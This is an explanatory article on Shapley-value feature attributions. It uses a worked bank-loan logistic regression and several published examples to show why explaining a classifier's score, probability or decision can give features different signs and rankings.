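# Why Shapley explanations of one model can disagree in sign and feature ranking across its outputs

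## Shapley values and the three outputs of a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as loans that borrowers will or won't repay. Shapley values are a popular way to explain which pieces of information drove a particular prediction. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Machine-learning researchers later applied the rule to models by treating the input features as the players and the prediction as the proceeds, most influentially in SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. Each feature gets a number. On the usual reading, which *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) spells out, the number's sign gives the direction in which the feature moved the prediction, and its size gives the strength of the feature's influence.

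For the same model and the same applicant, a feature's Shapley value can change sign, and the ranking of features can change, depending on which of the classifier's outputs is explained. Suppose a bank's model uses two features, yearly income and missed payments. An applicant earns 40,000 and has missed one payment. The bank compares this applicant with two earlier borrowers, one earning 70,000 and the other 20,000, neither with a missed payment. If the bank explains the model's internal score, income counts against the applicant, with a Shapley value of −0.5. If it explains the probability of repayment, which it computes from that score alone, income counts in the applicant's favour, at +0.12. The missed payment is the most important feature for the score, but income is the most important for the probability.

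The change of sign is a sign disagreement, and the change in the order of features by absolute Shapley value is a ranking disagreement. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) found both kinds of disagreement in two standard statistical models and concluded that a model has no unique Shapley explanation.

### Score, probability and decision

The bank's model is a logistic regression, which starts from a weighted sum of the features:

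score = −2.4 + 0.1 × income in thousands − 0.6 × missed payments

The applicant's score is −2.4 + 4 − 0.6 = 1. This number is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of repayment. It has no upper or lower limit. (Software documentation often uses the names "margin" or "raw output" for it.)

To get the probability, the bank passes the score through an S-shaped function that always rises and stays between 0 and 1:

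probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

For a score of 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is 0.73.

The decision is 1 (lend) if the probability reaches a cutoff and 0 (decline) otherwise. With a cutoff of 0.75, the applicant narrowly fails. The bank would decline the same people if it instead compared the score with 1.10, the log-odds of 0.75.

Kumar and Chandran define the same three outputs for logistic regression and for the probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve. They point out that a bank may want both the probability, to estimate its expected default rate, and the decision, to accept or reject applications, from the same model. The explained output is the number that the Shapley values divide among the features.

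All three outputs here increase as repayment becomes more likely. If a bank modelled default instead, every sign would be reversed, so comparing signs only makes sense when the outputs all increase with the likelihood of the same outcome.

### From the value function to the Shapley value

To divide a prediction among features, Shapley's rule needs a number for every subset of the features, including the empty one. The value function, v, supplies these numbers. For a set S of features, v(S) is the expected value of the output being explained, given only the values of the features in S.

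The features outside S still need values, since the model won't run without them. These values come from the two earlier borrowers, who are the reference cases. If only the missed payment is known, combining it with each borrower's income gives scores of 4 and −1, which average 1.5. For the probability, each score goes through the S-shaped function before averaging, which gives 0.982 and 0.269, with an average of 0.625. For the decision, one combination passes the cutoff and the other fails, so the outputs are 1 and 0, which average 0.5.

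| Known features | Expected score | Expected probability | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 0.696 | 0.5 |
| Income only | 1.6 | 0.832 | 1 |
| Missed payment only | 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0 |

The top row holds the base values, which are the average outputs over the reference cases. The bottom row holds the applicant's outputs. Shapley values divide the difference between the two rows among the input features.

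With two features there are only two orders in which to learn them, and the Shapley value of income is the average of what income adds in each:

φ(income) = ½ × {[v(income) − v(none)] + [v(both) − v(missed payment)]}

Learning income lowers the expected score by 0.5 in either order, from 2.1 to 1.6 if it comes first and from 1.5 to 1.0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.5. For the probability, income adds 0.136 if it comes first and 0.106 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.121. The missed payment's Shapley values are −0.6 for the score and −0.086 for the probability. For the decision, income adds 0.5 if it comes first and subtracts 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is zero. The missed payment therefore accounts for the whole change of −0.5 in the expected decision.

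The general formula, for d features, is

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The weight looks forbidding but is only the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before feature i. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit of exact calculation at around 20 features. Beyond that, most methods estimate, though for some kinds of model, such as ensembles of decision trees, there are fast exact algorithms.

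The score of a logistic model is a weighted sum, so the order in which features enter makes no difference, and each feature's Shapley value is coefficient × (value − mean). For income, that is 0.1 × (40 − 45) = −0.5, which doesn't depend on the other feature.

### What the axioms settle

The case for Shapley values rests on a uniqueness theorem. Exactly one way of dividing the total satisfies these four conditions:

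- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the base value.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every subset get equal shares.
- **Null player:** a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- **Linearity:** the shares for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of the separate shares.

(Shapley's own list was shorter. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives three axioms, with efficiency and the null player condition rolled into one.)

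The uniqueness proof, which Sarpong and Commey summarize, is short. Take a game that pays 1 if a particular group of players is all present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group get nothing, by the null player axiom. Players inside it are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split the 1 equally. Every value function whose empty set is worth zero is a weighted sum of such games, and linearity then fixes the shares for all of them. (Subtracting the base value from v brings any explanation into this form.)

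The uniqueness proof takes the value function v as given. The axioms don't determine whether a bank's v should average scores, probabilities or decisions, or whose records should supply the stand-in values. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) described a series of incompatible methods that all produce Shapley values, and wrote that this multiplicity renders the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is a little strong, since the theorem does guarantee one answer per value function. But people who cite the theorem in support of a particular explanation often need it to justify their choice of value function as well, which it can't do.

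If the bank asked for a single explanation of all three outputs together, and that explanation had to satisfy the four axioms, it would get the same three conflicting explanations. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* that when the axioms apply to a list of outputs, the only admissible attribution is the ordinary Shapley value of each output taken separately.

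### Where the stand-in values come from

The simplest value function uses a single reference, one fixed record that supplies every stand-in. Against the borrower who earns 70,000, the applicant's income has a Shapley value of −3 on the score and −0.20 on the probability. Against the borrower who earns 20,000, the values are +2 and +0.45. The two outputs therefore give income the same sign against each borrower, but opposite signs in the averages, which are the earlier figures of −0.5 and +0.12. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that when stand-ins are drawn from a group of reference cases regardless of the known features, the Shapley values are always the averages of the single-reference ones.

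The choice of reference cases determines which comparison the Shapley values explain. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, applied to a case where both equal 1. With a reference of (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With a reference of (1, 0), the second feature gets the full 1, since it is the only one that differs. Merrick and Taly show the same effect in a model of default risk built on data from the lending platform Lending Club. When they compared a rejected high earner with all applications, income and credit score both had attributions of 0.00. When they compared the same applicant only with accepted applications, both rose to 0.02, and the debt-to-income ratio rose from 0.00 to 0.03. The comparison with accepted applications seems more useful to a rejected applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest also matching the reference to the applicant on features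 nobody can change, such as age, so that these drop out of the explanation.

The second choice, which researchers have argued over for longer, is whether the stand-ins should depend on the known features. The bank above drew them independently, pairing the applicant's missed payment with both borrowers' incomes regardless of whether people who miss payments tend to earn less. Researchers call this approach "marginal" or "interventional". The alternative, called "conditional" or "observational", draws stand-ins only from cases that share the known values.

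Independent draws can produce impossible combinations of feature values, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns, while conditional draws can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Merrick and Taly illustrate the second problem with a model that hires movers purely for being male, in a population where 90% of applicants are men and all the good lifters are among them. For a man who lifts well, independent draws give 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting. Conditional draws give 0.05 to each, because anyone who knows that an applicant lifts well can infer that he is a man. The conditional result would badly mislead an auditor looking for discrimination. *RelShap* (2026) calculates that in a weighted sum of two features where the first determines the second, exactly half of the second feature's attribution moves to the first.

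Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between independent and conditional draws depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans and reset each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with those that had the highest Shapley values. The log-odds of default fell much faster when the Shapley values came from independent draws, so these values are the better guide for applicants who want to change the model's output. The researchers then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and explained a model trained to predict it. Ranking the genes by Shapley values from conditional draws recovered more of the 40. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) favours conditional draws but still calls the choice unsettled.

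When the features are statistically independent, the two kinds of draw give the same Shapley values. Kumar and Chandran assume independence for this reason, so any remaining disagreement in their results must come from the choice of output.

### Changes of units, and what isn't one

Some changes of output don't affect the signs or ranking of the Shapley values. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) writes the Shapley values as a fixed table of weights applied to all the v(S). For a given feature, the weights are positive on subsets that contain it and negative on those that don't. Because these weights sum to zero, adding the same constant to every v(S) leaves the Shapley values unchanged. Multiplying every v(S) by a positive constant multiplies every Shapley value by that constant.

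So a bank may report its score as credit points, say 600 + 50 × score. The base value becomes 705 and the applicant's result 650. Income now contributes −25 points and the missed payment −30. These contributions are 50 times larger than on the original score, but their signs and ranking are the same. Expressing a probability as a percentage also preserves the signs and ranking.

The effect of a given change in log-odds on the probability depends on the starting score. Going from a score of 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the probability, while going from 4 to 5 adds 0.01. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a model with two redundant cues for the same answer, where removing one cue might cut the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but lower the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

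Averaging log-odds also gives a different result from averaging probabilities, which matters because value functions are built from averages. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which log-odds of 0 and 4 are equally likely. Their average is 2, but averaging the corresponding probabilities and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.05. Converting scores to decisions discards even more information. Raising a score from 1.0 to 1.1 can change a refusal to an approval, while raising it further to 10 has no effect on the decision.

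None of these steps puts a lower-scoring applicant ahead of a higher-scoring one, but an increasing transformation can still change the signs of Shapley values. The bank's base values show this. The average score of the two earlier borrowers, 2.1, corresponds to a probability of 0.89, but their average probability is only 0.70. The applicant is therefore below average on the score and slightly above average on the probability. By efficiency, the Shapley values must add up to −1.1 for the score and +0.035 for the probability. Both features have negative values for the score, so at least one must have a positive value for the probability.

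## Why an increasing transformation can change signs and rankings

Even a model with a single feature can produce a sign disagreement. A single feature can be learned in only one order, so its Shapley value is the model's output for the case being explained minus the average output over the reference cases. Suppose four reference cases have scores of 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the case being explained has a score of 1.

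| Output | Case | Reference cases | Average | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 2 | −1 |
| Probability | 0.731 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9997 | 0.625 | +0.106 |
| Decision (cutoff 0.75) | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The case scores 1 higher than three reference cases and 7 lower than the fourth, so the average difference is −1. Its probability is 0.231 higher than each of the three but only 0.269 lower than the fourth, because a probability can't go above 1. The average difference in probability is therefore positive. For the decision, the case and those three reference cases all fail the cutoff and only the fourth passes, so the average difference is negative again.

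An increasing transformation never reverses the order of the outputs for the case and a reference case, although the decision can be the same for both. It does change the size of the difference between them. The Shapley value averages positive and negative differences, so changing their sizes can change the sign of the average.

A case's Shapley values for the score and the probability both rise with its score, but they cross zero at different points. The Shapley value for the score is zero at a score of 2, and the one for the probability is zero at a score of 0.51, the log-odds of 0.625. Any case with a score between 0.51 and 2 therefore has a negative value for the score and a positive one for the probability. The value for the decision changes sign at the cutoff, 1.10, so a case with a score of 1.5 has Shapley values of −0.5 for the score, +0.19 for the probability and +0.75 for the decision.

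The Shapley value can also be positive for the score and negative for the probability. If the reference scores are 0, 0, 0 and −8 and the case has a score of −1, its Shapley value is +1 for the score and −0.106 for the probability.

### Reweighting the changes in score

The same arithmetic works for any number of features under two conditions. The score must be additive (a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, as in logistic regression), and the stand-in values must be drawn from the reference cases independently of the known features.

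Take one feature and one reference case, r. Replacing the reference case's value of that feature with the explained case's value changes the score by an amount d(r). Since the score is additive, d(r) is the same whichever other features are already known. Now apply an increasing function g to the score. If the score was s before the replacement, the output changes by

g(s + d(r)) − g(s) = d(r) × (average slope of g between s and s + d(r))

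The slope depends on s, and so on which features came earlier, but it is never negative. Averaging it over all the orders in which the features can enter gives a weight, w(r), and the feature's Shapley value against this one reference case is d(r)w(r). Averaging these single-reference values over all the reference cases gives:

Shapley value for the score = average of d(r)

Shapley value for the transformed output = average of d(r)w(r)

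For the score itself, every slope is 1. (If d(r) is zero the feature contributes nothing, and w(r) can be any non-negative number.)

The bank's applicant earns 40,000 and has missed one payment. The next table shows how to calculate the Shapley value of income for this applicant's probability of repayment.

| Reference borrower's income | Change in score, d | Slope if income enters first | Slope if income enters second | Weight, w | d × w |
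|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | −3 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.068 | −0.204 |
| 20,000 | +2 | 0.215 | 0.231 | 0.223 | +0.446 |
| Average | −0.5 | | | 0.146 | +0.121 |

The applicant's income is between the two borrowers' incomes, but closer to the poorer borrower's. However, the richer borrower's score is 4.6, where the S-shaped curve is nearly flat, so the comparison with the richer borrower gets less than a third as much weight on the probability scale as the comparison with the poorer one.

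An average of products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

average of d(r)w(r) = (average d) × (average w) + covariance of d and w

The first term on the right has the same sign as the Shapley value for the score, unless the average weight is zero. The sign therefore flips when the covariance has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude. For income, the first term is −0.5 × 0.146 = −0.073 and the covariance is +0.194, so their sum is +0.121.

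An equivalent condition, which is easier to check by hand, compares two ratios. The first is the total size of the feature's negative changes in score over the reference cases, divided by the total size of its positive changes. The second is the average slope for the positive changes divided by the average slope for the negative ones, with each average weighted by the size of the changes. The Shapley value for the probability is positive when the second ratio is larger than the first. For income, the first ratio is 1.5 and the second is 3.3, so its Shapley value for the probability is positive. In the one-feature example, the ratios were 2.3 and 6.

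This limits sign disagreements between the score and the probability. Suppose every score in the calculation, including those of the part-applicant, part-reference combinations, lies between −1 and 1. The slope of the S-shaped curve then stays between 0.197 and 0.25, so two average slopes can't differ by more than a factor of 1.27. A feature keeps its sign if its positive and negative totals differ by more than this factor. For scores between −3 and 3, the factor is 5.5, so the totals must differ much more to guarantee the same sign. Consistent with this, Kumar and Chandran found almost no disagreement between these two outputs when the scores varied little.

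An increasing transformation can reverse the sign of a feature's Shapley value only if the feature raises the score relative to some reference cases and lowers it relative to others. The applicant's missed payment can't change sign, because neither reference borrower missed one. The change in score is −0.6 for both, and no set of non-negative weights can make the average positive.

Features with large changes on both sides do occur in real data. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bicycle rentals and explained one prediction of 210 rentals. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, against 47 for temperature, because its positive and negative values nearly cancelled. Yet it was the most important feature in over 60% of the single-reference comparisons. With 100 randomly chosen reference cases, the average for the hour was −10, with a 95% confidence interval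 from −36 to 15. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1. Their model predicts a count, so it has no separate log-odds and probability outputs to compare. But a modest reweighting or a different sample of reference cases could easily change the sign of an average like this one.

### Signs against a single reference

With a single reference, no averaging is needed, and the Shapley value for the transformed output is d × w. Since w can't be negative, the feature either keeps the sign it had for the score or drops to zero. For the probability, w is always positive, so a feature that changes the score keeps its sign. For the decision, w can be zero, as it is in the one-feature case for the comparisons with the three references at 0, where both sides fail the cutoff.

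Versions of this result first appeared in the economics of cost sharing. In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, Friedman and Moulin (1995) studied rules for dividing the cost of production among people who demand different amounts of different goods. One of their axioms, demand monotonicity, requires that nobody pay less by demanding more. They considered only rules that are additive in the cost function and charge nothing to people whose demand never affects the cost. Of these, the rules that satisfy demand monotonicity and don't depend on the units of measurement are exactly the ones that charge each person what they add to the cost as people join in some order, or an average of such charges over random orders. The Shapley value averages over all orders with equal weight.

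Sundararajan and Najmi adapted the axiom to models. If a model's output never falls when a feature rises, then raising the feature in the explained case, with everything else fixed, shouldn't lower that feature's attribution. They proved that the single-reference Shapley value is the only attribution method that satisfies this condition, linearity, symmetry, the null player condition, invariance to the features' units and zero points, and some technical conditions.

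Dangxing Chen (2023) gives a short proof in *Can I Trust the Explanations?* that the single-reference Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity. Raising the feature's value in the explained case raises or leaves unchanged the output of every combination that uses that value, and does not affect the other combinations. Every difference in the Shapley formula therefore stays the same or grows, and so does their weighted average. The sign result follows because the Shapley value is zero when the feature has the same value in the case and the reference, and raising the case's value from there cannot make the Shapley value negative.

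Demand monotonicity still holds after averaging over several reference cases, as Sundararajan and Najmi note, but the two outputs can then give a feature opposite signs. With a single reference case, the feature's Shapley value is zero for both outputs when the feature equals its reference value. After averaging over cases with different values, the outputs can reach zero at different points. For the bank's applicant, the Shapley value of income rises with income for both the score and the probability. It reaches zero at 45,000 for the score, the average income of the two reference borrowers, and at about 33,800 for the probability. Between those incomes, it is negative for the score and positive for the probability.

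If the stand-in values depend on the known features, demand monotonicity can fail too. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the function 100x + y and three equally likely records, in which (x, y) is (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). The Shapley value of y is +16.1 for (1, 0) but −7.9 for (1, 1), although the function increases with y. Learning that y is 1 makes it less likely that x is 1, and x has 100 times the weight of y. The sign is unexpected even for this plain weighted sum, without any transformation, because d(r) is no longer the only thing that changes when y becomes known.

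### Rankings against a single reference

Suppose that, against a single reference, feature i's signed effect on the score is larger than feature j's (+2 is larger than +1, and −1 is larger than −2). Then i's Shapley value is at least as large as j's after any increasing transformation.

To prove it, write out both Shapley values and split each sum into the sets that contain the other feature and the sets that don't. When one sum is subtracted from the other, all the terms with both features or neither cancel, which leaves

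φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ over all S without i and j of [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})]

where n is the number of features. The weights are all positive. In each of the differences on the right, the combination with i has a higher score than the combination with j, and an increasing function can't put it lower. So φᵢ is at least φⱼ.

*Ranking sets of interacting objects via semivalues* (Lucchetti, Moretti and Patrone, 2013) uses a more general form of this formula that covers a family of rules including the Shapley value. Game theorists use the term "desirability" for the underlying principle that a player who adds at least as much as another to every group gets at least as large a share. *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025) lists this principle among the well-known properties of the Shapley value.

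If two features both raise the score or both lower it, the one whose Shapley value is further from zero is more important. Two such features therefore keep their order, though they can tie. They tie when the applicant is compared with the borrower who earns 70,000. Income changes the score by −3 and the missed payment by −0.6, but both have a Shapley value of −0.5 for the decision, because neither alone would lead to rejection but the two together do.

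The ratio between features' Shapley values can change a good deal even when their order doesn't. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the output is the cube of the sum of two features, which equal 5 and 1 in the explained case and are both 0 in the reference. Their Shapley values are 5 and 1 for the sum, but 170 and 46 for the cube, a ratio of 3.7 to 1.

The result also doesn't cover importance per unit of a feature. Chen considers the output log(1 + 10a + 9b) with a = 4, b = 1 and a reference of zero. Feature a contributes more in total and has the larger Shapley value, 2.7 against 1.3. But the Shapley value per unit is about 0.7 for a and 1.3 for b, even though a unit of a adds 10 inside the logarithm and a unit of b adds only 9. Chen worries that if a lender counts long and short payment delays as separate features, a customer might divide each attribution by the number of delays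 and conclude that long delays matter less. Chen trained a neural network on credit data, constrained it to treat longer delays as worse, and found the same reversal for a borrower with two payments at least 90 days late and one between 60 and 89 days late.

### Features of opposite sign

In the proof, the transformation preserves the order of the signed values, but importance rankings use absolute values. When one feature raises the score and another lowers it, their importance ranking can change even against a single reference.

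Suppose the reference has a score of −2, and three features, X, Y and Z, change the score by +2, −2.2 and +20. Y is slightly more important than X for the score. For the probability, the contributions of X and Y depend on the order in which the features enter:

| Order | X adds | Y adds |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | +0.381 | −0.400 |
| X, Z, Y | +0.381 | 0.000 |
| Y, X, Z | +0.085 | −0.104 |
| Y, Z, X | 0.000 | −0.104 |
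| Z, X, Y | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Z, Y, X | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Average | +0.141 | −0.102 |

X is now clearly more important than Y. Their signed order hasn't changed, since +0.141 is still above −0.102.

The swap depends on Z. Once Z has entered, the probability is almost exactly 1, and neither X nor Y can change it much. Y's largest contribution, −0.400, comes when it enters right after X, on the steep part of the curve. In one of the two orders that begin with X, Z enters before Y, and Y then contributes almost nothing. X contributes most when it enters first, so it makes its largest contribution in both of those orders.

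Without Z, the Shapley values of X and Y would be +0.233 and −0.252, in the same order of importance as for the score. With only two features and a single reference, the order can never reverse, apart from ties. By efficiency, the two Shapley values add up to the total change in probability, which can't have the opposite sign to the total change in score. If the negative feature is larger in magnitude for the score, the total change in score is negative, so the negative feature must be at least as large in magnitude for the probability.

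The bank's model has only two features, so its ranking disagreement must come from averaging over the two borrowers. Compared with either borrower alone, income is more important than the missed payment for both the score and the probability. When the score contributions are averaged, income's −3 and +2 mostly cancel, so income ranks below the missed payment.

Other attribution methods can avoid the swap. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and Najmi compare with the Shapley value, moves all the features together in a straight line from the reference to the explained case and adds up the effects along the way. When the score is a weighted sum of the features, it multiplies every feature's change in score by the same slope. In the example above, X, Y and Z would get +0.089, −0.098 and +0.890, in the same proportions as for the score. But integrated gradients can violate demand monotonicity,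 as Chen points out, and it doesn't prevent sign disagreements across several reference cases. With one feature, integrated gradients and the Shapley value give identical results, so the example with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 8 applies to both.

### Interactions in the score

The sign result relied on d being the same whichever other features are known. Many models, including most ensembles of decision trees, have interactions, meaning one feature's effect on the score depends on the values of others. A feature can then raise the score in some combinations and lower it in others, and the sign can flip even against a single reference.

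In a hypothetical lender's model, a mortgage counts slightly against people with low incomes and in favor of people with high incomes. An applicant has a high income and a mortgage, and the reference applicant has neither.

| Known features | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 |
| Mortgage only | −1 | 0.269 |
| High income only | 4 | 0.982 |
| Both | 7 | 0.999 |

The mortgage subtracts 1 from the score if it enters first and adds 3 if it enters second, so its Shapley value for the score is +1. It subtracts 0.231 from the probability if it enters first and adds 0.017 if it enters second, so its Shapley value for the probability is −0.107. The mechanism is the same as before, except that the comparisons with opposite signs come from different orders of entry instead of different reference cases.

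Applying a cutoff can also change the sign of a Shapley value. *Tackling Uncertainty in Coalitional Games* (2022) includes a game with players a, b and c in which c adds 3 when it comes first, −1 when it joins a, 1 when it joins b and 2 when it joins a and b together. The Shapley value of c is +1.67. If each group's worth is replaced with 1 when it is at least 5 and 0 otherwise, adding c to a lowers the result from 1 to 0, because a alone is worth 5 and a and c together are worth 4. Adding c to any other group makes no difference, so the Shapley value of c becomes −0.17.

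Interactions can't change the sign of a feature's Shapley value if adding the feature always moves the output in the same direction. More generally, a feature has a non-negative Shapley value if adding it to any set S never lowers v(S) (Chen, 2025, *Explaining Risks*). With a single reference, this condition still holds after an increasing transformation. A model that can only lower the score in response to missed payments would therefore give them a consistent sign, however strongly they interact with income. The corresponding condition for rankings is that adding i to any set of other features gives at least as high an output as adding j.

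Game theorists have asked more generally when a ranking of players depends only on the order of the groups' worths. Doignon, Moretti and Öztürk (2022), in *On the Ordinal Invariance of Power Indices on Coalitional Games*, call a game stable if every other game with the same order of groups ranks the players in the same way. Against a single reference, the score and the probability form such a pair of games, since the probability of each combination is an increasing function of its score. (These rankings go by signed values, so a swap like the one between X and Y doesn't count as instability.)

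For three players, Lucchetti and colleagues worked out the exact conditions. Applied to the Shapley value, their result covers two situations in which i is sure to stay above j under every strictly increasing transformation, given that i is worth more alone. In one, i is also worth more than j in the company of the third player, k. In the other, j is worth more in k's company, but the reversal fits inside the original gap, so that

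v({i}) ≥ v({j, k}) > v({i, k}) ≥ v({j})

with at least one of the outer inequalities strict. The Shapley values of i and j differ by half of v({i}) − v({j}) plus half of v({i, k}) − v({j, k}), and in this arrangement the first difference is always the larger. In any other arrangement with a reversal, some strictly increasing transformation stretches the second difference until j overtakes i.

With several reference cases, even the order of the sets can change, because the averaging comes after the transformation. In the bank's model, the set with no known features has the highest expected score of the four but only the third-highest expected probability.

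### The SHAP library's example

*How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, in the documentation of the SHAP software library, demonstrates a ranking disagreement. The data are 500 rows of random numbers with four features, A to D. The score comes from a made-up rule that adds 1 if A is above 0 and 100 if B is above 1.5, and ignores C and D. (The text beside the code gives B's threshold as 2.) In the explained case, A and B are both 0, so the rule adds neither amount.

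| Output | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.506 | −6.0 |
| Probability | −0.113 | −0.027 |

B is about twelve times as important as A for the score, but A is about four times as important as B for the probability. The signs don't change, and they couldn't, because A and B each add at least as much to the score in every reference row as they do in the explained case.

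The reweighting formula reproduces these numbers. The values for the score imply that 253 of the 500 rows have the bonus for A and 30 have the bonus for B, because 253/500 × 1 = 0.506 and 30/500 × 100 = 6. The values for the probability fit if 15 rows have both. Against a row with only A's bonus, losing 1 point lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.5, a slope of 0.231. Against a row with only B's bonus, losing 100 points lowers it from almost 1 to 0.5, a slope of 0.005. Missing B's bonus lowers the score a hundred times as much as missing A's but lowers the probability only about twice as much, and A's bonus is more than eight times as common.

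Both SHAP rankings are valid, each for the output it explains. The score measures evidence in log-odds, and on that scale going from a probability of 98% to 99.99% is a much bigger step (5.3) than going from 50% to 60% (0.4). Choosing to explain the probability instead means treating the second step as more important.

The example also shows that a ranking disagreement can come entirely from the averaging, because the score and the probability rank A and B the same way against each of the 500 rows. Against the 15 rows with both bonuses, B is more important for both outputs; its Shapley value for the probability is −0.384, compared with −0.116 for A. Against the rows with a single bonus, only the feature behind that bonus matters for either output.

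## How often the outputs disagree in a two-feature logit and probit model

The worked cases so far all contain a disagreement, so they don't show how common disagreements are. Kumar and Chandran estimated this by simulating a million cases at a time from a model with two features. In their middle setting, one of the features had opposite signs for the score and the probability in 6.45% of cases, and for the score and the decision in 21.63%.

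### The model and its formulas

The two features are independent and normally distributed. Kumar and Chandran rescale each so that its mean is 0 and its coefficient is 1, which gives

score = β₀ + x₁ + x₂

The intercept β₀ is therefore also the mean score. The standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ measure how far each feature typically moves the score, and feature 1 varies more. The decision is 1 if the score is at least 0, or equivalently if the probability is at least 0.5. The stand-in values come from the whole normal distribution instead of a list of reference cases.

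Normal distributions make the averages easy to calculate. While a feature is unknown, the score is a normal random number with mean m and standard deviation s. In the probit model, the probability at score z is Φ(z), the chance that a standard normal random number falls below z. Averaging over an uncertain score adds a second source of normal variation, so the expected probability is Φ(m/√(1 + s²)).

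The logistic curve has no formula this simple. Kumar and Chandran approximate it with Φ(score/√λ), where λ = 8/π, or about 2.55. The approximation is never off by more than about 0.018. Setting λ = 1 gives the probit model, so one table covers both:

| Known features | Expected score | Expected probability | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | β₀ | Φ(β₀/√(λ + σ₁² + σ₂²)) | Φ(β₀/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)) |
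| Feature 1 only | β₀ + x₁ | Φ((β₀ + x₁)/√(λ + σ₂²)) | Φ((β₀ + x₁)/σ₂) |
| Feature 2 only | β₀ + x₂ | Φ((β₀ + x₂)/√(λ + σ₁²)) | Φ((β₀ + x₂)/σ₁) |
| Both | β₀ + x₁ + x₂ | Φ((β₀ + x₁ + x₂)/√λ) | 1 if β₀ + x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0 |

The Shapley values follow from the two-feature formula. For the score they are just x₁ and x₂. For the probability, feature 1 gets

φ₁ = ½ × {[Φ((β₀ + x₁)/√(λ + σ₂²)) − Φ(β₀/√(λ + σ₁² + σ₂²))] + [Φ((β₀ + x₁ + x₂)/√λ) − Φ((β₀ + x₂)/√(λ + σ₁²))]}

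and swapping the subscripts 1 and 2 gives φ₂. The formula for the decision is the same with λ = 0, except that the term for both features becomes the decision itself, 1 or 0. (Anyone who wants to reuse the logit version should take it from the paper's appendix. Several expressions in the discussion of disagreements print λ where √λ is meant. The slip makes no difference for probit, where λ is 1, and doesn't affect the paper's conclusions.)

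When β₀ is 0, the three base values (the mean score, the mean probability and the mean decision) all correspond to 0.5. They differ when β₀ is positive. With β₀ = 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, the mean score in the logit model corresponds to a probability of 0.73, but the mean probability is 0.64 and the mean decision is 0.67. This gap can make signs disagree, as in the bank's model, where the applicant was below average on the score and above average on the probability, but signs can also disagree when β₀ is 0.

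### A shift in the score and a loss of uncertainty

One example uses the probit model with β₀ = 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, and a case with x₁ = −0.1 and x₂ = 2.

| | Score | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Feature 1 known | −0.1 | 0.472 | 0.460 |
| Feature 2 known | 2 | 0.814 | 0.841 |
| Both known | 1.9 | 0.971 | 1 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | −0.1 | +0.064 | +0.059 |
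| Shapley value of feature 2 | +2 | +0.407 | +0.441 |

Feature 1 is slightly below its mean, so it lowers the score. Yet it has a positive Shapley value for both of the other outputs. (The logit model gives it +0.040 for the probability.)

Kumar and Chandran's explanation is that learning a feature's value both changes the expected score and removes the uncertainty about that feature. Only the first effect matters for the score, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on how widely its terms vary. But uncertainty pulls the expected probability and decision towards 0.5, so removing it moves them away from 0.5, up if the expected score is positive and down if it is negative.

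Suppose feature 2 is known to be 2. The expected score is 2, but feature 1 has a standard deviation of 2, so there is a 16% chance that the score is below the cutoff. Learning that feature 1 is −0.1 lowers the expected score slightly but eliminates that risk. Lowering the expected score by 0.1 while the uncertainty stays the same reduces the expected probability by 0.012. Removing the uncertainty then raises it by 0.169.

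If feature 1 enters first, the shift subtracts 0.016, and the loss of uncertainty subtracts another 0.012 because the expected score is now just below 0. Averaged over the two orders, the shift contributes −0.014 and the loss of uncertainty +0.079, which add up to the Shapley value of +0.064.

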